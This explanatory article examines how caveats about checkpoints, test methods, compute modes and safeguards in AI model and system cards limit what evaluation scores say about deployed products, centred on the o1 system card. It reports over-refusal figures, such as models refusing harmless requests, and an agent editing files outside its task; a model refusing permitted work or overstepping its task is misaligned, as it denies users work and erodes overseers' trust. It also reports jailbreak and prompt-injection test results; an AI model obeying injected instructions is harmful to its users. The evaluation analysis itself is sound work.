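# How caveats about method and model version limit what AI evaluation results say about deployment

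## What a test result states and what a deployment claim needs

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it performs badly. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as its filters and monitoring. Both usually contain caveats about the model version, method and conditions used in testing. Those caveats matter because readers mostly want to know how the released product will behave for its users, which the developer did not test directly.

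### Where the cards come from and who reads them

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the format as a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. Makers of electronic components already published datasheets showing how a part performs under different test conditions, but machine learning had no equivalent, so people discovered systematic errors only after release. For instance, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

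The proposed card has a field for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can attach known bugs to the right version. In one example, the paper compares versions 1 and 5 of Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, on the same set of artificial comments. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5, which the developers had trained to reduce that bias, treated the groups far more equally. A single set of results for both versions would have misdescribed one of them, and the paper concludes that each new release needs an updated card.

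Their template also ends with a section for caveats. In the one for a smile detector, they noted that the test photographs were not labelled for skin type, a known source of uneven errors. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading presentations of results. They also recommended outside audits.

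A few years later, Meta presented system cards in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) as a way to explain its ranking and recommendation systems to everyday users and others. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), described an overview of a system's components and how they interact. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits this work with the argument that a card for the model alone is not enough, because risk arises in the whole system, from data to product.

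According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it; organisations must apply for Mythos. A test of the bare model's knowledge of viruses applies equally to both, but a claim about what the public can get from Fable also needs evidence about its safeguards.

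The documents have also grown. The card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was 124 pages long, according to Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), which compares release documents from four developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, threat modelling and the company's internal use of the model, as well as a log of later changes.

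Mitchell and colleagues expected readers to include engineers choosing a model, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, and people affected by a model's outputs. Samadi adds regulators and journalists. A few outsiders go through the cards chapter by chapter, as Mowshowitz (2026) does in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Most of these readers have a question about deployment but find a table of test scores.

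### The terms

Developers save a model's state at several points during training. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently because of the training between them. The release version is the checkpoint and settings that users get on a stated date.

One product name can refer to more than one version of a model. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept users of Codex, its coding tool, on the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, distinguishes the two by month. A score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without the month would be ambiguous.

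A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model in a test or a product. It determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers, how much text it sees at once and how many attempts it gets. People use the terms differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results, from an agent harness, which lets the model act through tools. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says the field's vocabulary has grown faster than agreement on what it means. As Anthropic points out, testing an agent means testing the model and its harness together.

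Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or extra training. It helps show what a determined person could make the model do, but is less informative about what the model does for a casual user.

System-level safeguards are protections outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers, monitoring, and added instructions. Production traffic means the requests that real users send to a deployed model.

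### From a score to a claim

A test result is a score for one version of a model, under one method, on one set of inputs, at one time. A deployment claim describes how a system will behave for its real users over a period. The two can differ in version, method, inputs and time.

| | Test result | Deployment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One checkpoint with its settings | The release version, and often its successors under the same name |
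| Method | One harness, grader and number of attempts, with safeguards on or off | The product as users get it, with its own tools, instructions and safeguards |
| Inputs | A fixed set of prompts or tasks | Production traffic |
| Time | The days of the test | Weeks or months of use |

Each row needs its own argument, and evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, rerunning a test on the release version removes the doubt about model version, but it doesn't make the test prompts any more like real requests.

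Sometimes a developer can choose a method to fit the claim. For the August update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that setting covers the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find out how much the models could do. Both choices make sense, but they mean that the safety and capability scores in the same card come from different configurations of the model.

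The same card contains a case where test and deployment results differed. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new Sol's messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses on that subject when it tried the new model on live users. The company did not explain the mismatch but said it would investigate. The simulations may have exaggerated the problem, or the live trial may have been too small or too short to catch a rare failure, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

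Readers often lack the information to make the argument. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* set out headings for documenting a model but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, did not prescribe how to link each capability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring behind it. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that developers who report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models, reports systematic gaps of this kind.

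Samadi follows the chain further, to the decision to release a model. A benchmark score serves as evidence of a capability, the capability is relevant to an account of how harm could occur, that account justifies a threshold, the threshold triggers a safeguard, and the safeguard supports the decision to release. Each step adds uncertainty, but the final statement can sound as firm as the score did.

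### An invented example: "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests"

A developer might announce that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests. This sounds like a claim about deployment because it gives no date or conditions and refers only to "the model". A thorough model card would add the date, the conditions and the model version.

The developer tested a checkpoint in early March and released a later one in April. It sent the March checkpoint 2,000 harmful requests in English, each once and as a single message, with the system-level safeguards switched off. Of these requests, 1,900 were blunt, and 100 hid the same aims behind a story or a research project. An automated grader judged the answers. The checkpoint refused all the blunt requests and 80 of the disguised ones, for an overall refusal rate of 99% (1,980 of 2,000).

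The result no longer shows that the April release refuses 99%, because the training in between may have raised or lowered the rate. To support that figure, the developer would have to rerun the test or show that nothing it changed could affect refusals.

*Method.* The test made only one attempt per request, so it doesn't show how often a persistent user would fail. If every attempt had an independent 99% chance of refusal, the model would refuse ten attempts in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, and a hundred in a row with probability of only about 37%. But it's also possible that the same 20 requests succeed every time and the rest never do, and the test can't distinguish between these cases.

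The test ran without the product's safeguards, so the 1% rate may overstate how often users would receive harmful material. A classifier in the product might have blocked some of those 20 answers.

The score also does not show whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would get 100%. For example, OpenAI (2024) reported in the system card for its o1 model that the older GPT-4o avoided unsafe output in 99% of cases on a test combining text and images, but complied with only 48% of the harmless requests.

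The 99% refusal rate depends on the share of harmful test requests that are disguised. If half of the harmful requests in production traffic were disguised, the same checkpoint would refuse 90% of them; if all were, it would refuse 80%. The o1 card also gives a real example: GPT-4o scored 99% on OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests and 71.3% on a harder one. Users send an unknown mixture of easy and hard requests, so neither figure is the refusal rate in deployment.

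The 99% is also not enough to calculate how many harmful answers the product gives in a day. That depends on how many harmful requests people send, which a test set made up entirely of harmful requests doesn't measure.

A test result from March does not establish how a model behaves in October. By then the developer may have changed the model or its instructions, and users may have found new ways to disguise their requests. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it opened a web page for continuing results, writing that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch" (quoted by Tom's Guide in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). The company's list of cards, *Deployment safety*, now includes updates and addenda for models that changed after release.

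The test result still supports some conclusions. The March checkpoint refused 1,980 of the 2,000 test requests. The 20 failures show that it could produce harmful answers, whatever the mix of requests in deployment. Comparing it with another model on the same test under the same conditions is also informative, at least for requests like these. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate, about 98.5% to 99.4%, reflects only chance in which requests were sampled, so it does not account for a different checkpoint or a different kind of user.

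### Specific caveats and general disclaimers

A specific caveat names a difference between what the developer tested and what a reader might take the result to be about. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that it ran its main safety tests "without system-level safeguards", so the scores do not describe the whole product. It also built those tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Anthropic similarly warns in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) that it tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

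Each of these caveats blocks a particular inference, and some also indicate which way the error would go. Working safeguards should make the product harder to misuse than the model alone. Deliberately hard prompts should make failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. A specific caveat also shows what evidence is missing. For example, someone could rerun the tests with the safeguards on.

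A general disclaimer is a statement that results may vary. In the o1 card, OpenAI named the checkpoints it tested and wrote that exact figures for the production model "may vary slightly" with system updates and other factors. That is surely true, but it applies equally to every number in the card, so it gives readers no reason to discount one more than another. "Slightly" is also a claim about the size of the difference, and would need its own evidence. One way to spot a general disclaimer is to ask whether it could appear unchanged in another company's card.

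Caveats about method and model version often appear together. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that the figures for older models might vary slightly from those it published at launch because it had tested the latest versions of those models. It added that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not generally compare scores across cards. Part of an apparent trend from one card to the next could come from changes in the grading.

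Even a good, specific caveat usually omits the size of the difference between the test result and the deployed product. For example, OpenAI's statement that its production safeguards make it "much more difficult" to get harmful help from Astra includes no number. Readers can tell from the caveat that they shouldn't treat the score as a measure of the product, but they still don't have such a measure.

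Developers can also name only the differences they know about. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluations.

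## The o1 system card and the versions it tested

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, and a smaller model, o1-mini, in September 2024, and o1 itself in December. It published a card titled *OpenAI o1 System Card* each time. The September card covered only o1-preview and o1-mini, and some of the results in the December card came from a version of o1 that OpenAI did not release.

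### What OpenAI disclosed on 5 December

OpenAI published the December card, a 49-page PDF, with the model. On page 2, OpenAI included a general disclaimer that production figures "may vary slightly" and wrote that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", which doesn't identify the checkpoint that produced a given number.

OpenAI was more specific about the version it tested on page 15 of the o1 system card, where it introduced its Preparedness tests. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, and at the time it had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. An internal advisory group rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the rating was medium or below once safety measures were in place. OpenAI wrote that the model it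 had tested as o1 "was a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning it had been through safety training but was not quite the release version. It also repeated its disclaimer about production figures, but without the word "slightly".

The first version of the card disclosed that the Preparedness results did not come from the released model. It had similar remarks about the outside testers. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". Red teamers, the experts who try to make a model misbehave, had worked with various snapshots between October and early December. The American and British AI safety institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", but OpenAI left out their results.

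OpenAI didn't name any checkpoint, including the one it used for the tests of refusals, jailbreaks and factual errors. It also didn't explain how the near-final model differed from the released one, or why results from one should hold for the other. In the results, it called the near-final model simply "o1", so anyone who turned straight to the cybersecurity chapter would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

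OpenAI had also tested a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview for its September card, according to a note in the December card's persuasion chapter. The note says that the December card's o1-preview results now come from the final checkpoint. Taken literally, this means that the December card compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1.

### Scores that made o1 look worse than its preview

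o1 scored lower than o1-preview on OpenAI's cybersecurity test and several other Preparedness tests. The cybersecurity test used more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. The model had common hacking tools, 12 attempts at each challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. o1 solved fewer challenges than o1-preview at all three levels of difficulty.

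| Test | o1 (near-final) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, high-school level | 46% | 50% |
| Capture the flag, college level | 13% | 25% |
| Capture the flag, professional level | 13% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| MLE-bench (at least a bronze medal in machine-learning competitions, ten attempts) | about 24% | 37% |
| BioLP-Bench (questions on laboratory protocols) | 33–34% | 36% |

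Some of these gaps are small. If the hundred or so capture-the-flag challenges were spread evenly over the three levels, each would be worth about three percentage points, and o1-preview's lead at the professional level would be a single challenge. The gaps at college level and on MLE-bench are harder to explain by chance. But on 25 reasoning puzzles from trading firms' competitions, the near-final o1 scored 57–60%, well ahead of every other model OpenAI tested.

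OpenAI attributed the gap in capture-the-flag results largely to "better instruction-following of o1-preview". In a task with dozens of steps, a model can understand a vulnerability and still fail because it issues a command in the wrong form or strays from the prompt. This fits OpenAI's finding that o1 often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly. OpenAI rated o1 low risk for cybersecurity, the same rating it had given o1-preview.

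On release day, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel wrote that, by OpenAI's own benchmarks, o1 was worse than the preview in many ways. Patel suspected that the company had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time to make it more usable. The scores did not describe the released product, though both guesses would have been reasonable if they had.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1", and later that the Preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well". Roon wrote that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way", and was not sure why the company hadn't communicated this better. When another user asked why OpenAI didn't rerun the tests and revise the card, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had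 to write more of these cards, and that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous rather than show off what they could do.

If OpenAI tested a weaker checkpoint than the model it released, the scores understate the released model's dangerous capabilities. In advertising, this would merely undersell the model, but here it weakens OpenAI's claim that the model is safe.

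### Mowshowitz's criticism

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz preserved these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a long critique published in mid-December. He had drafted a chapter-by-chapter review of the card before realising that the model it covered was not the one OpenAI had released. In the draft, he had already expressed disbelief at the autonomy results, because they implied that o1 was no better than o1-preview, and everyday use suggested otherwise.

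Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of communicating badly, supplying the wrong information, and possibly not running the tests meant to show that the released model was safe to release. He also thought the scores were too low to fairly measure even the weaker checkpoint. On 11 December he asked the company which parts of the card reflected the released o1, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

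Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a medium rating in more categories than OpenAI gave it, though a high rating would have surprised him. OpenAI had already rated the model medium overall, because of persuasion and weapons, so another medium rating would not have stopped the release. He worried that the same combination of mistakes could one day lead a company to rate a high-risk model as medium and release it.

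He had no list of checkpoints, so he had to guess which model each test had used. He assumed that OpenAI had not used the released o1 for its own refusal and jailbreak tests. He assumed that METR had tested the released o1, because METR's results were impressive.

### The list of 19 December

On 19 December, OpenAI added a passage to the web version of the card that names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI ran its safety, chain-of-thought and multilingual tests on the release checkpoint, and the external red teaming and Preparedness tests on the near-final one. According to the passage, the two checkpoints share a base model, and the training between them brought "better format following and instruction following". A footnote dates the addition, but the date at the top of the page is still 5 December.

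| Tests | First version, 5 December | List, 19 December | Mowshowitz's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors, bias | No checkpoint given | Release | Not the release |
| Multilingual | No checkpoint given | Release | None |
| External red teaming | Various snapshots; an earlier checkpoint for METR | Near-final | Unsure; probably the release for METR |
| Preparedness | Near-final | Near-final | Not the release |

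The list confirms the most serious part of the criticism, that OpenAI decided whether o1 was too dangerous to release by testing versions other than the one it released.

Mowshowitz had written that there was no proper system card for o1 "aside from the outside red teaming reports", but the list shows nearly the opposite. The outside testers had the near-final model, and OpenAI's own safety tests covered the released one. He had also asked why OpenAI could not find time to say on the card that it was out of date. OpenAI had done so for the Preparedness tests, in one sentence on page 15, and the first version also mentioned that METR had used an earlier checkpoint. Mowshowitz went through the whole card chapter by chapter and still got the wrong idea about METR, so the disclosure wasn't working very well.

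On a harder set of harmful requests, o1 gave safe answers 92% of the time and o1-preview 93.4%. Mowshowitz guessed that o1 showed no improvement because OpenAI hadn't tested it. According to the list, OpenAI had tested it, so the released model did score slightly lower. It also refused more of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, complying with 94% against o1-preview's 97.6%. These differences are small, but they fit poorly with Roon's claim that o1 was better in every meaningful way.

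The jailbreak results are less clear. StrongReject measures how safely a model responds to the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques. In the PDF of 5 December, o1 scored 0.72 and o1-preview 0.84, and Mowshowitz hoped that "the real o1" had reversed the decline. The list shows that 0.72 was the real o1's score. But the current web page gives o1-preview 0.66, which makes o1's score an improvement. No footnote on the page mentions the change, which could be a correction or an error. The page has at least one error in a nearby table. It gives 0.70 for a measure of o1-preview's sensitivity to age, where the PDF gives 0.07, and the average printed beside the 0.70 is consistent only with 0.07.

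The list is also tidier than the rest of the card:

- The list assigns the chain-of-thought tests to the release checkpoint. But in the chapter on those tests, OpenAI still describes running its deception monitor on answers from o1-preview, and using o1-preview to check the summaries of reasoning that users see.
- It assigns all external red teaming to one near-final checkpoint, while the red-teaming chapter still refers to various snapshots over about two months.
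- In the web version's appendix, OpenAI calls the model that Apollo Research tested for scheming "o1-redteam", a name that is not on the list. The PDF had called it "o1".

A reader can't tell whether o1-redteam was another name for the near-final checkpoint, or whether METR's "earlier checkpoint" was the near-final one or an older one.

### Whether the near-final results still applied

OpenAI said that both checkpoints had the same base model (the model after the first and largest stage of training) and that later training had made only incremental improvements. It therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" to the later checkpoint. It didn't publish a comparison of the two checkpoints on any test.

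A shared base model is weak evidence that two versions will perform alike, because later training can bring out or suppress much of what the base model can do. In one task in the card, an agent had to find the genetic sequence of the Ebola virus in a public database. The research version of o1-preview, which had no safety training, never succeeded, while the launched version scored 100%. OpenAI described the two versions as differing in their later training, though ten attempts at one task can exaggerate the difference in performance.

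Whether the results apply to the released model therefore depends mostly on what "incremental" means. A small change in training can have a large effect on a score if it removes whatever was holding the score down. OpenAI had already blamed instruction following for most of the capture-the-flag gap, and it listed instruction following as one of the two things it had improved before release. The capture-the-flag scores were therefore among the results least likely to carry over. OpenAI's next small reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 0% on a test that involved reproducing code changes by the company's engineers. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) again blamed poor instruction following, along with confusion over the format for using tools.

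The argument is stronger when applied to risk ratings instead of scores. If better instruction following had closed the whole gap with o1-preview, the released o1 would have solved about 50%, 25% and 16% of the challenges. OpenAI rated o1-preview low for cybersecurity with those results. A low rating for o1 could still have been wrong if it combined o1-preview's instruction following with better reasoning and scored higher. Roon's description of the released model suggests that this happened, but o1 would not necessarily have reached medium.

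It's less clear how the later training would have changed the red-teaming results. Red teamers rated the near-final o1 safer than the older GPT-4o in about 60% of their comparisons. In a public jailbreaking contest, about 6% of attempts to get harmful text from the same near-final model succeeded. A model that follows instructions better might follow its safety rules more closely, or it might be more helpful to an attacker who gets past them. OpenAI could have found out by rerunning a sample of the successful attacks on the release checkpoint.

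Within two months, OpenAI published some evidence on the size of the difference. In the o3-mini card, it reported a score of 48% for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, up from 40.9% for the near-final checkpoint, using the same type of harness, Agentless. OpenAI had also cut the test from 500 tasks to 477, but dropping those 23 tasks would have raised the old score only to 42.9%, even if o1 had failed all of them. The other five points could come from a better version of o1 or from repairs to the test setup. The figure is consistent with Roon's account but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI did not specify which version of o1 it had used.

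The same card lends some support to Mowshowitz's suspicion about ratings. o3-mini was the first model OpenAI rated medium for autonomy, largely because of its SWE-bench results. With Agentless, the launched o3-mini scored 39%, well below o1's 48%. o3-mini's best score, 61%, came with a more capable set of tools, which OpenAI did not report trying with o1. With those tools, o1 might well have received a medium rating too.

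### The versions that the card left out

OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December, before it published its list, so the release checkpoint had been the newest o1 for just 12 days. A second footnote mentions the launch and excludes the improved version from the card, along with "any potential future model updates to o1". This caveat is specific and useful because it rules out citing the card for the later model.

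Later figures give some idea of how much o1's scores could change. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared those models with the latest version of o1 and noted that the numbers "may vary slightly" from those at launch. Several scores were unchanged, including the 92% on the harder set of harmful requests. But the share of harmless requests that o1 complied with on the standard test fell from 93% to 86%, and its success rate in resisting developer messages meant to trick it into using a forbidden phrase rose from 70% to 89%. These changes of 7 and 19 percentage points are larger than "slightly" suggests, though changes to the tests or graders may account for part of them.

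Neither version of the card mentions o1 pro, a mode that OpenAI launched alongside o1 for its highest-paying subscribers and that uses more computation for each answer. Mowshowitz asked repeatedly whether anyone had tested it. The case for carrying over the near-final results addresses only changes in training, but extra computation can raise performance without further training. In its discussion of SWE-bench, OpenAI wrote that more computation at the time of answering would likely improve o1's score. The card doesn't indicate whether OpenAI had unpublished results for o1 pro or regarded the o1 ratings as covering it.

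### Checkpoint lists in the next two cards

When OpenAI published its o3-mini system card on 31 January 2025, the card already listed which model version each evaluation used. The card again names a near-final checkpoint and a launched one, but the near-final checkpoint was used for much less of the testing, only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges. OpenAI wrote that all other evaluations were on the final model. It also dropped "slightly" from its general disclaimer about production figures, and repeated the near-final checkpoint's name in the descriptions of the tests that used it, where readers who skip the introduction will still see it.

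OpenAI also narrowed its claim about carrying over earlier test results. For o1, it said those results were "applicable". For o3-mini, it said only that the "risk recommendations" based on them remained valid. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since a score can change by several points without changing the rating.

One exception is missing from the o3-mini list. The 61% on SWE-bench, the model's best result on the test that OpenAI cited for its medium autonomy rating, came from "a non-final checkpoint that differs slightly" from the launch candidate. OpenAI disclosed this in the test's description, but it contradicts the statement that everything except the red teaming and two persuasion tests used the final model. The 22-point gap between the two o3-mini scores therefore reflects a change of checkpoint as well as a change of tools.

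OpenAI also used the near-final o1's results in the o3-mini system card. It reported that o3-mini solved 61%, 21% and 21% of the capture-the-flag challenges at the three levels, and compared these with o1's scores from the December card instead of testing o1 again. It warned that the older scores came from slightly different versions of the challenges and were for reference only, but did not mention that they came from an o1 checkpoint it had never released. The comparison was therefore between the launched o3-mini and an unfinished o1 with a known weakness at this kind of task.

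OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini scatters information about versions through its chapters. Where the o3-mini card lists the versions tested, this card has only a note about comparison scores. Red teamers who tested how the models handle images used several near-final checkpoints, and OpenAI pooled the results. METR tested earlier checkpoints over 15 days. For the Preparedness tests, OpenAI evaluated intermediate checkpoints and then ran "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates".

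That sweep partly fixes what went wrong with o1, because it runs the automated danger tests on a model very close to the released one. However, it is easier to trace a particular number to a particular checkpoint with the o3-mini card.

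## Applying results to other versions, before and after release

OpenAI applied results from a near-final o1 to the released version, which had slightly more training. Developers may also apply a model's results when they release it in a mode that uses more computation or with different safeguards, or they may rely on tests of an earlier model. They keep changing the product after release, but the scores in its card usually stay the same.

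### How recent cards identify the tested version

Anthropic and xAI now name a default version and then note exceptions. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its results came from the final snapshots unless it specified otherwise. Readers need to find the exceptions to know which version produced a score. Anthropic wrote at the start of its findings on catastrophic risk that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but explained two pages later that several of the biology scores came from an earlier snapshot.

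The earlier snapshot was a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic had a good reason to use it, because a model that refuses parts of a test scores below its real ability. Anthropic described the snapshot as representative of the final model, but warned that some of the reasoning errors its expert testers saw might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Using this version may therefore have introduced a smaller bias of its own.

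xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a similar default: results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless xAI states otherwise. Outside testers had only an early snapshot, which they used to probe the model's refusals and audit it for deception and scheming. Since the card contains none of their findings, this caveat doesn't change how to read any of its scores. It does mean that the outside testing was not a check on the model xAI released.

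It can be harder to tell which version of an older model was tested. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI uses the latest versions of older models for comparison, which suits a customer choosing between today's models. But "GPT-5.6 Sol" in that card may be a different checkpoint from "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its own launch card, so a reader can't treat the results in the two cards as a history of one model.

### The same weights with more computation

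OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a mode called gpt-5-thinking-pro. It has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as gpt-5-thinking but runs more computation in parallel on each question. OpenAI did not rerun the gpt-5-thinking safety tests on the pro mode. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the gpt-5-thinking results as "strong proxies" for how the pro mode would perform.

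How well the ordinary mode's results predict the pro mode's depends on what the test measures. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts, and the pro mode makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer. The pro mode would then solve the problem 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Real gains are smaller because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and picking the best answer is difficult. Still, the ordinary mode's capability score could be well below the pro mode's.

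For refusals, it is uncertain even whether the pro mode is safer or less safe than the ordinary one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of eight attempts will produce one. A selection method that favours the most detailed answer might pick the harmful one nearly every time it appears, which would make the pro mode less safe. A method that favours answers within policy would almost never pick it, so the pro mode would be safer.

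OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested thinking-pro on its biological evaluations, because extra computation can raise performance and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the company's High threshold in that area. It was sensible not to rely on a proxy here, since a few extra points might change the rating of a model close to the threshold but would make no difference to one far below it.

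OpenAI had made a blunter version of the argument for o3-pro a few months earlier, when it said that o3-pro had the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that system cards are called that because safety depends on more than the model. He said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro on the charts, since its results were presumably different.

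The dispute arose again in 2026 over GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, and critics objected that the company's best model had none. Others answered that the pro models appear to be the ordinary model plus software that gathers several lines of reasoning and selects the best. Anyone can build something similar by querying the ordinary model many times. They argued that if the ordinary model is safe to release to people who would do this, OpenAI's own version adds no new danger.

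The critics conceded that they had missed the "strong proxies" passage in the GPT-5 card, and that it might be more accurate to call GPT-5.4 Pro a new system than a new model, but they kept their recommendations. OpenAI had thought it worth testing the earlier pro mode on biology, and outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed the same testing, or whether OpenAI had done it privately.

The defence of GPT-5.4 Pro works only if OpenAI tested the ordinary model the way a determined user would run it, with many attempts per task rather than one and a good method of choosing between them. An outsider's imitation of pro mode may also be weaker than the real one, because OpenAI's API hides the model's full reasoning. The critics therefore had the better case on disclosure, even if GPT-5.4 Pro was no more dangerous in practice.

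xAI provides some direct evidence on how much the mode matters. Grok 4.20 can work as a single agent or as several agents together, and xAI ran some of its tests both ways. With a jailbreak added to a harmful request, the violation rate was 1% for the single agent and 2% for the group. One measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, improved slightly in the group and another got slightly worse. The group was less good at judging its own accuracy on a set of expert-level questions, with a calibration error of 0.26 against 0.19.

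These differences are small, which supports using one mode as a proxy for the other on ordinary refusals. But xAI published only single-agent results for biology, chemistry, hacking and a test of explicitly malicious tasks, where the single agent's violation rate was 30%. Extra agents could plausibly help most with long tasks like these.

More computation can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software projects, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, according to Anthropic. At higher settings its code was correct more often, but the model also made more edits to files outside the task, which count as failures on the test.

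### The same weights with different safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, as do the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic generally tested Mythos to find out what the underlying model could do, and Fable to find out what the public would experience. Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 when it announced the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reasoned that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because both were the same underlying model.

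That reasoning covers only the answers the shared model writes, and other models answer some requests sent to Fable. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as related to cybersecurity, most of the company's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. A score for Fable can therefore partly reflect the performance of these other models.

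Fable 5.1, the version the public can use, shares its weights with Mythos 5.1, but Mythos's cybersecurity results reveal very little about Fable's performance. With safeguards off, Mythos wrote working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic did not report cybersecurity scores for Fable because its classifiers fired consistently across all the tests, and concluded that Fable's performance was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Yet the card's executive summary credits both Fable and Mythos with the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released, which is misleading about Fable because it is true only of the shared weights.

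The comparison with Opus 4.8 applies only to requests that the classifiers catch. Someone who disguised a request well enough to get past them would reach the stronger model, so the claim that Fable adds nothing for attackers needs separate evidence that the classifiers are hard to fool. Anthropic's testers tried to defeat them and found no jailbreak that the company rated as critical, though it described jailbreaking as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

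Safeguards against misuse can make other results worse. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic tested Fable's resistance with the fallback models switched on, and recorded which model was answering when attacks succeeded.

| Prompt injection test | Share passed to a fallback model | Successful attacks on fallback models | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
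|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% of requests | 9.77% of requests | 0 of 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | About 64% of requests | All of the successful attacks | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Browser use | 16% of attempts | 21 | 8 |
| Benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company | 23% of runs | 1 of 1,653 runs | 4 of 5,471 runs |

These results come from tests without the extra filters that Anthropic uses against prompt injection in many of its products. Across the 1,100 attempts in the browser test, attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of the cases that the classifiers passed to a fallback model and in under 1% of the rest. The classifiers don't choose requests at random, so the cases they passed on may have been easier to attack. On Gray Swan's benchmark, falling back made no difference.

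The headline figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure Opus 4.8, which handled nearly all the requests. With the older coding attacker, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5, but this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 itself is easier to trick. For a customer deciding whether to use Fable as a coding agent, though, 9.26% is closer to the relevant number, because the customer gets the fallback too. With Anthropic's prompt injection filters added, the rate fell to 2.05%.

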